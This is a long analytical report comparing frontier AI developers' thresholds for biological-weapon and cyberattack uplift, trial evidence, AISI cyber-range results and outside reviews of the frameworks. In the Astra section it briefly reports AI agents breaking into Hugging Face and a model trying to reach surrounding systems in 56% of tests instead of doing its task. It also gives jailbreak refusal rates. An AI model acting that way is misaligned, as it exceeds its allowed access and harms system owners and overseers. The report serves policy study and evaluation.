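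The Forum also pointed out that Amazon's and Meta's thresholds depend partly on whether people can carry out complex laboratory work reliably or consistently. These two thresholds describe a level of success, while the other four describe an amount of help. Suppose 1 novice in 1,000 can complete a dangerous task without a model and 10 in 1,000 can complete it with one. The model has made success ten times as likely, which could be significant help, but 99% of the novices still fail, so it has not enabled anyone to do the task "reliably", as Amazon's threshold requires. A tester could therefore clear this model under Amazon's threshold but worry about it under Anthropic's.

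In the Forum's general description, a model crosses the threshold by meaningfully reducing the "expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled person needs. A model could halve the time needed without changing the share of people who succeed, and a trial that counted only successes would miss that effect.

The definitions also differ in whether a model must help with every step or only one. Anthropic's wording is "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with any of them is enough. Amazon and Microsoft use "and". A model that helps novices make a known agent but not spread it crosses Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but, on a literal reading, not Amazon's or Microsoft's.

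The Forum advised companies to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, and to base that decision on several kinds of evidence. It conceded that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It did not want anyone to treat the threshold by itself as a measure of danger, because good instructions don't provide a laboratory or restricted materials.

### Changes in wording since May 2025

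Several of these definitions have since changed, OpenAI's the least. In the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, the second tier for weapons has the same novice and the same 2021 baseline. The first tier, however, covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no year. The examples for the second tier mention help that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. The table therefore seems to use two baselines, and a tester would have to decide whether "the open internet" means the internet of 2021. The wording of the older Preparedness Framework may also change, because OpenAI is rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

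Meta replaced a scenario in which small groups "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols with one in which they increase the impact of an attack that would otherwise have done little harm. The second version of its framework also has a different baseline from the one the Forum described. The framework covers only "net new" outcomes, which must be impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". In June 2025 the Forum had reported that Meta counted other frontier models among the existing tools, so either Meta changed its baseline or the Forum's description was imprecise. The difference is large, because if other companies' models count as existing tools, fewer outcomes are net new as those models improve.

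Anthropic's threshold for non-experts is now called CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the policy, it covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is narrower than the old wording, which had "or" instead of "and". The quoted sentence also gives no baseline year, although the policy could set one elsewhere.

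Anthropic has reworded its higher threshold, CB-2, too. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the change in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. CB-2 had referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet it in version 3.3, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been one if the company had always applied the threshold this way, but an outsider reading only the text would conclude that the threshold had gone up.

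METR's December 2025 comparison showed that Google's threshold had changed from the increase in a person's ability to the additional harm expected, which still has to be measured against a baseline. The six definitions were therefore probably worded more alike in the month the Forum described the consensus than they are now.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The companies disagree most openly about the baseline in the definition. A fixed baseline is the set of tools that existed in some past year, while a moving baseline is whatever the public can use on the day of the test. A model's marginal risk is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do with the baseline. Absolute risk is the total danger from all sources.

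The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, even when everyone agrees on the success rates. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task with the tools of several years ago, 20% with the best tools open to the public today, and 25% with a new model. The uplift is 2.5 times against the old tools, a fixed baseline, but 1.25 times against today's tools, a moving one. If a company's specialists take "significant" to mean at least a doubling, the model is over the threshold on the fixed baseline and well under it on the moving one.

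The company then releases the model, which becomes one of the publicly available tools. Three more releases follow, each 1.25 times as helpful as the one before.

| Illustrative release | Novices who succeed | Uplift over the best public tools at the time | Uplift over the old tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 20% | not applicable | 2.0 times |
| first | 25% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| second | 31% | 1.25 times | 3.1 times |
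| third | 39% | 1.25 times | 3.9 times |
| fourth | 49% | 1.25 times | 4.9 times |

Measured against the moving baseline, none of the four releases comes near doubling the success rate, but together they raise it from 20% to about 49%, a factor of 2.44. The Forum warned about this "risk creep", which can happen even when the releases come from different companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same process as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

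The first row shows the weakness of the fixed baseline. Before any release, the tools available to everybody already double the old success rate. A model no better than those tools would exceed the threshold, but withholding it would protect nobody, because an attacker could use the other tools.

That is the main argument for a moving baseline, and it is strong. Besides the handicap to careful companies, the Frontier Model Forum mentions that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also considers a focus on marginal risk sensible in general. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, since a tester can compare two groups of volunteers but can't count the world's would-be attackers.

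*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise favours limits on the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger. It argues that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, a condition companies' definitions mostly ignore, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to success rates. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the rate but adds only one success per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds twenty.

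The argument for a fixed baseline depends on the table's last two columns. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its biosafety brief that a baseline year prevents a "shifting goalpost", where each new model looks unremarkable next to its predecessors while absolute ability grows to a level that calls for a response from society. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. It warns in particular of a slippery slope when companies that release a model's files compare each release with their own previous one. The concern is greater for such releases because nobody can recall the files.

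With a moving baseline, the maximum possible uplift also falls as public tools improve. Once those tools let 80% of novices succeed, no model can show an uplift of more than 1.25 times, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. A threshold set above 1.25 times could then never be crossed.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a related objection to the whole concept, using the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of going wrong. If going wrong means causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, even though a disaster is almost certain. The numbers are extreme, and the post objects to using marginal risk to excuse such gambles, not to using it in a laboratory trial. But the same arithmetic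 holds for any threshold that each company applies only to itself.

Some companies compare safeguards as well as abilities. GovAI noted that their frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework sets several conditions for doing this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, under which the company would stay more cautious than the rival and press for regulation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down version 3.0 of Google's framework for allowing the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. A year earlier, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

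Companies aren't always clear about which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Even a stated year can be ambiguous. The paper treats 2023-level technology as a baseline without modern AI, but ChatGPT was already public when 2023 began, and GPT-4 appeared that March. A tester who lets the control group use 2023 chatbots will measure less uplift than one who doesn't.

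The two baselines suit different decisions, so an assessment can use both. A fixed year is better for judging whether a model's ability is dangerous, because the danger doesn't depend on how many rivals have the same ability. The other baseline is better for judging whether holding the model back would prevent harm, which does depend on the rivals. Anthropic's earlier policy roughly followed this division. It used a 2023 baseline to assess a model without safeguards and the provision about rivals to decide which safeguards the model needed. Publishing both figures would take little more work than publishing one. With 2.5 and 1.25 side by side, a reader would see that the model is dangerous by past standards and only a small step beyond what is already public.

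The Forum itself made a weaker suggestion, that developers might commit to safety standards as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This would stop a company's standards from falling below its competitors', but the baseline would fall if all the companies relaxed their standards.

A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against every year. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, testers have to keep modern AI away from the control group, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Volunteers have also already used chatbots for years. The largest laboratory trial so far had to deal with both problems.

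### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial much larger than earlier hands-on laboratory studies. According to the paper, most published experiments on people before 2026 tested planning on paper or looking up information. The few hands-on laboratory studies, including one that Anthropic reported in 2025, were small (ten or fewer participants), short, or both. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the new trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over its design.

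The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half were studying biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. The first group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The control group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally.

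The volunteers worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instruction beyond safety training. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many volunteers completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

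Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and it would have reversed if two more people with AI had succeeded.

The other results weakly favour AI. In cell growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

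Because so few people finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI had a positive effect was 85.5%.

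The trial was too small to answer its question because the tasks were harder than expected. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that a 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group.

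A second experiment from the same month, which tested people at a computer, found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on sets of biology questions and coding problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold increase, which is a ratio of odds; the ratio of success rates is about 3.4. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well. Novices with AI often came close to human experts or passed them.

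The two experiments are compatible, because models that answer questions well may still be poor at teaching someone to keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues suspected that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right question to ask next. Both experiments measured what the companies call uplift for novices, but a company that relied on the computer tasks would see much more risk in the same generation of models than one that relied on the other experiment.

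### Whether a trial could settle a threshold

"Significant" has different meanings in a trial that finds "no significant difference" and a safety framework that refers to "significant uplift". In statistics, a significant result is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain, while in the frameworks, significant uplift is help large enough to matter. A company could truthfully announce that a randomised trial had found no significant uplift from AI, and readers would probably conclude that the models gave little help, even though the trial's results are also compatible with a model that doubles a novice's chances of success.

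The trial is most informative about the definitions that describe a level of success. Amazon's threshold requires a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Only about 5% of the people with AI completed even the laboratory stages, with the materials supplied, so models like those of mid-2025 seem to have been well short of that threshold for beginners like these. The result also suggests that these models had not crossed the threshold in Meta's original scenario, in which small groups consistently carry out complex laboratory work. Success alone would not have shown that a model was responsible, since five people in the control group succeeded without one.

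The same result can't show whether a model meets the definitions based on how much it helps. The control group, which had the internet but no AI, is a fair approximation of the baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic used. But neither company's definition specifies whether 1.42 times is "meaningful" or "significant", and the plausible range includes both a trivial effect and a serious one. A company that adds special safeguards only when it has shown uplift would therefore release the model without them, while one that omits them only if it can rule uplift out would add them, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 a month before the trial began. Opus 4 was one of the models that the volunteers used, and an upper bound of 2.62 times would not have given Anthropic a strong reason to reverse that decision.

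Microsoft's baseline includes models that anyone can download, but the trial's control group could not use them. The 1.42 figure therefore includes any help an existing public model would have given, while Microsoft would want to measure only the additional help. Measuring this would take a third group with access to older models, and more people in every group, because the difference would probably be smaller. Google's threshold concerns expected harm on a severe scale. Assessing it would require estimates of how many people would try to cause such harm, which a laboratory trial cannot provide.

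Hong and colleagues advised against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, which made their work easier than a real attempt. Other features of the study probably understate what AI could do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and specialised biology systems have improved since. By the time the researchers published in February 2026, six months after the last session, companies had replaced most of the models tested.

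Companies' own trials could be quicker, but outsiders would learn less from them. In its March 2025 brief on reporting, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies publish who took part in a biological evaluation, its general method, its main findings and its limitations. It advised them to share the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted experts, or keep them private, because the details could help an attacker. The concern is reasonable, but the list of items to publish doesn't separately include the tools available to the control group, which are harmless to disclose and which readers need to know to interpret any figure for uplift. The Forum noted that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check such claims and publishing the evidence carries less risk.

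Without a decisive trial, the companies fall back on expert judgement. *CB Threat Models* records that Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model likely to have crossed CB-1, the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, partly because the model saves even experts substantial time. The time savings for experts may well mean that beginners would benefit too, but the trial of 153 novices is a reason for caution, since the models helped them much less than the models' scores on biology tests had suggested.

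## Cyberattack thresholds and the models tested against them in 2026

Cyberattacks are easier to test directly than biological weapons because a model can attack a simulated network from beginning to end without endangering anyone. Laboratory tests for biological weapons have to replace the most dangerous steps with harmless ones. In April and May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same simulated network. Outsiders could then compare each company's assessment of its own model with AISI's results.

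### The thresholds in the Forum's February report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) collected definitions from the Forum's members and reported an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the "non-expert uplift" threshold if it significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the "autonomous cyberattack" threshold if it can execute an attack from end to end without human intervention.

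The table breaks down the definitions that the Frontier Model Forum quoted. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a program that its makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What the model does by itself | Target or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | automates the development and use of exploits | new, "high-value" vulnerabilities |
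| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | not stated | "significantly enhance or automate" destructive attacks | not stated |
| Google | not stated | not stated | attacks that add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | not stated | breaks into a whole network, or finds zero-days and reliably exploits them | a "best-practice-protected" corporate network, or popular, well-secured software |
| Microsoft, "High" | a low-to-medium skilled person | not stated | highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
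| Microsoft, "Critical" | a low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | not stated | "major vulnerabilities", or "hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, "High" | not stated | automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | "reasonably hardened" targets, or "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | not stated | develops zero-day exploits "without human intervention", or plans and executes novel attacks from a stated goal | "many hardened real world critical systems", or hardened targets |

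Meta also has a third threshold, for widespread economic damage through fraud and scams.

These definitions support the autonomy threshold better than the non-expert one. Only Microsoft mentions low-skilled people. Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and the other four companies don't specify who the attacker is. The Forum wrote that almost all the thresholds focus on how much a model helps people, but Meta's and OpenAI's mostly describe what a model can do by itself. The "non-expert" consensus therefore seems to be partly the Forum's interpretation of its members' intentions. The Forum explains that threshold as a meaningful reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need, repeating the formula from its biosafety brief.

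The two thresholds are also harder to distinguish in cyber than in biology. A model that can run a whole attack from one instruction also gives non-experts a great deal of uplift, because the person giving the instruction needs very little skill. In biology, someone still needs the lab skills to keep cells alive.

The Forum conceded that frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's "Critical" is an exception. The Forum also left open whether companies should worry more about a model that helps one attacker do enormous damage or one that helps thousands of beginners each do moderate damage.

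"Significant" uplift has no agreed meaning, and the Forum suggested that a consensus "may be useful". It had raised the same problem in biology in May 2025, but its discussion of cyber thresholds nine months later still contained no figure or worked example that a tester could apply.

The other is security "best practice", which Meta illustrates with a network that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. Suppose two companies' networks both fit that description, but only one has staff watching for intruders around the clock. If a model can break into only the unmonitored network, it is unclear from Meta's definition whether the model has crossed the threshold. The standard also rises as defenders improve, so the threshold changes even if its wording stays the same.

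According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the workstream aims to develop common approaches to cyber thresholds. The only publication the page lists is the February report, which predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the strongest models that AISI compared in the spring.

### Two companies' models on one network

AISI calls its simulated network "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so AISI doesn't test whether it could break in.

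AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the result doesn't show what it could do with the industrial ones.

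In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. This checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The gap between 6 and 3 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the choice of checkpoint made no difference and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded either way, chance would split the successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. Completing "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence, since no other model had done so. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the recent trend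 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but the estimates point in the same direction as AISI's results.

Epoch AI also explains that some observers had called the two models equals because some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. AISI's April and May posts therefore describe models of different strength under the same name. A company that assesses one checkpoint and releases a later one could publish a verdict that is accurate for a model nobody outside the company will use.

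AISI's networks are also easier targets than most definitions require. They have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's first route to "High" requires "reasonably hardened" targets, and Meta's network threshold requires best-practice protection. A model could therefore finish all 32 steps in every attempt without meeting either definition.

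The results bear on the Forum's open question about many moderate attacks. Many small organisations have weak defences and nobody monitoring their networks at night. A model that can take over such a network in a third of its attempts could do widespread damage if many people used it. Thresholds that refer only to hardened targets would not cover this.

### The level each developer assigned

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the level as a precaution. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High" rather than "Critical". It didn't mention GPT-5.5, but that model came between the other two, so it was almost certainly "High" as well.

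Anthropic did not assign Mythos Preview a cyber level. The Forum's table includes a cyber definition from Anthropic, but the company replaced the policy containing that definition eleven days after the Forum published the table. Under the new policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for four catastrophic risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. It covered cyberattacks in a separate chapter of its *System card*. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, keeps thresholds for the same four risks, which don't include cyberattacks.

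Anthropic nevertheless decided not to make the model generally available, largely because of the model's cyber abilities. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. A footnote in the card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

| Model | "The Last Ones" | Cyber level from its developer | Access |
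|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none | internal version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | none | selected partners, for cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | "High", by inference | released, with cyber safeguards |

The model with no official cyber level did at least as well in AISI's test as the model that was probably "High", and the unlabelled model's developer restricted it more. Ranking the two by their official cyber labels would therefore put them in the wrong order.

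Mythos Preview might even have been "Critical" under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic reported that the model could autonomously discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI's definition requires functional zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, without human intervention. Major operating systems and browsers are hardened critical systems by most people's standards. Only an assessor with the full results could judge whether the model's successes covered enough systems and every level of severity.

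In June, Anthropic built the restriction into its products by launching one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without those safeguards. Anthropic released their successors the same way in September. It limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and judges that the model has reached CB-1 for weapons but not CB-2.

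Google's models are harder to compare because AISI's April chart of "The Last Ones" included only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closest thing to a shared measurement is CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks built by the security company Irregular. Epoch AI confirmed that the benchmark's scores are comparable across developers. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, completed none of the tasks. Meta's Muse Spark also completed none, while Mythos Preview completed 29.2% and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. These scores suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was far from being able to run an attack by itself. But Google defines its threshold by uplift and expected harm, so a score of zero doesn't settle whether the model reached it. The score also doesn't cover Google's later models.

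### OpenAI's evidence for "Critical"

Astra, OpenAI's first "Critical" model, came about seven months after its first "High" one. OpenAI based this classification partly on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included solutions, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, Astra developed working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

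This is strong evidence of ability, and more direct than a score on exercises, because the targets were real software. It fits the definition less closely, because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes successes against one browser and one operating system, in addition to V8. OpenAI may have tested more than it described. Its summary of the threshold for general readers is also looser than the threshold itself. The framework requires the model to work "without human intervention", while the summary refers to work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert's help at 3 of 30 steps would meet the summary's wording but not the framework's.

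OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests made with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest for the company's other layers of protection to catch. OpenAI also built simulations after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In these, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the simulations without its production safeguards, so they measure how the model itself behaves.

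OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it hasn't stated what refusal rate would have been insufficient. Outsiders can see that Astra is better protected than its predecessor, but without that figure they can't check whether it is protected enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and the system card, which OpenAI (2026) was still updating on 29 September, gives the same "Critical" verdict. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions first, and more defenders were to get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity and interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

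OpenAI's "Critical" threshold therefore led to a wider release than Anthropic's decision in April, which involved no threshold. By September the two companies' arrangements looked similar, with a blocked version for the public and a more capable one for vetted users.

### What rivals' frameworks would have called Astra

Astra would probably also have been rated "Critical" under Microsoft's framework, where that level, the highest, covers helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities and helping an expert attack hardened targets. OpenAI's "High" includes models that automate finding and exploiting operationally relevant vulnerabilities, and a beginner with unrestricted access to such a model would seem to get the help that Microsoft calls "Critical". If so, several of the models that OpenAI rated "High" between February and August would have been "Critical" on Microsoft's scale.

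Astra would also seem to cross Amazon's only cyber threshold, which concerns a moderately skilled person and new, high-value vulnerabilities. However, Amazon's baseline changes over time, and by September it included GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead over that model appears large enough to cross the threshold, but an equally capable model released a month later might not.

The browser result closely matches Meta's definition of automated discovery and reliable exploitation of zero-days in popular software, but Meta also requires that the model do this "before defenders can find and patch them". OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the maintainers. If Meta took that into account, its verdict would depend partly on how quickly the maintainers work. Meta would then set the risk level according to its release plans, so the result could be "High" or "Critical".

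The result is least predictable under Google's framework, because its cyber threshold, like its weapons threshold, requires an estimate of expected harm. Anthropic's current policy would give Astra no cyber level, although its old definition mentioned "novel zero-day exploit chains", which Astra produced.

These are differences of wording, which a shared definition could remove. They would remain even if all six companies had the same test results and were equally cautious.

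### Differences in how the companies test

Even with a shared definition, evaluators would collect different evidence. AISI gives a model ten attempts and counts the successes. According to Epoch AI, when OpenAI tests a model on OpenAI's own simulated networks, it reports whether the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30% of its attempts in AISI's test. A model with that success rate would pass an equally difficult network under OpenAI's rule more than 99% of the time, and a model with a 10% success rate would pass about 81% of the time.

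OpenAI's count suits the threat from a patient attacker, who can try 16 times and needs to succeed only once. The success rate per attempt also matters, because failed attempts in a real network may alert the defenders. A reader who saw "passed" in one company's report and "30%" in another's could easily think the first model was stronger.

Token budgets also affect the scores. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter tests, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take a human expert more than eight hours. In the simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that models would do better with more. The measured upper limit of a model's ability,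 which the companies' thresholds are meant to capture, depends partly on how many tokens testers allow.

The Forum notes that nearly every company treats zero-day discovery as a major marker, and the definitions from Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all combine finding a flaw with exploiting it. These abilities may need to be defined separately, as Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview suggests. Epoch AI found that the model was clearly a large improvement at writing exploits, but couldn't establish how much better it was at finding flaws.

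Among 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, models may have passed the marker that the Forum considers so important without any company changing a label, and "Critical" describes the point at which their ability to exploit flaws caught up with their ability to find them.

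### How sure a company has to be

OpenAI applied "High" to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution and to later models as an assessed level, so the label alone doesn't show whether OpenAI found that a model had reached that level or only suspected it.

Anthropic was cautious in April without applying a threshold label to its model. This let the company respond to the model's actual abilities without waiting to see whether they matched a definition written a year earlier, but its policy does not oblige it to make the same decision about the next model. OpenAI's threshold does oblige it to add safeguards, although OpenAI decides whether they are good enough. A commitment to hold back any model with a specified cyber ability, unless named tests show that the safeguards work, would be stronger than either approach, and neither company has published one.

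The speed at which models improve adds to the pressure to be cautious. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. At that speed, a company that waits for conclusive evidence about a model may not get it until after the model's successor has arrived.

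Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's", and would prefer third parties to decide whether a developer's arguments for safety are adequate. AISI is well placed to do some of this, but in these two posts it published scores without comparing them with any company's threshold. It wrote that it could not tell from its evidence when AI would reach a particular threshold or how models would perform against defended systems. It is now building networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These would be much closer to what OpenAI and Microsoft mean by a "hardened" target, provided that the companies agree on how well defended such a target is.

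## What outside reviewers found when they compared the frameworks

AISI tests models but does not apply the companies' thresholds to its results. Other outside reviewers have focused on comparing the frameworks and asking how binding their wording is.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a model of good risk management that some of the same researchers based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits and measures risk against them, what safeguards it promises, and who makes and checks the decisions.

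Each framework gets one of seven grades on each criterion. A subject that the company never mentions gets 0%, a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and only exemplary treatment gets 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower grade than "we will." Two researchers gave the first grades and two more checked them for consistency. The team published its quotations and reasons for all 780 grades, so readers can see the basis for each one.

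One criterion asks whether a company has described, at least in words, its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of danger. xAI got 50% because it sets a limit for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Another criterion asks for a tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, has described how bad a severe harm would be, but not what probability of that harm it would refuse to accept. Meta had the highest average across all the tolerance criteria, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

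Stelling and colleagues object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" because the companies don't tie them to any conditions an outsider could check, whether in numbers or words. Without a stated risk tolerance, a company in effect defines acceptable risk by whichever safeguards it chooses. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious if the company later relaxed its standards.

Companies that give figures for the harm they want to prevent give very different ones. OpenAI describes severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's limit is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid that killed nobody but cost $20 billion would be far over xAI's limit and well short of OpenAI's. It would roughly match the Frontier Model Forum's description, which put severe economic damage in the tens of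 billions.

The table gives the overall scores and the scores for two of the four groups.

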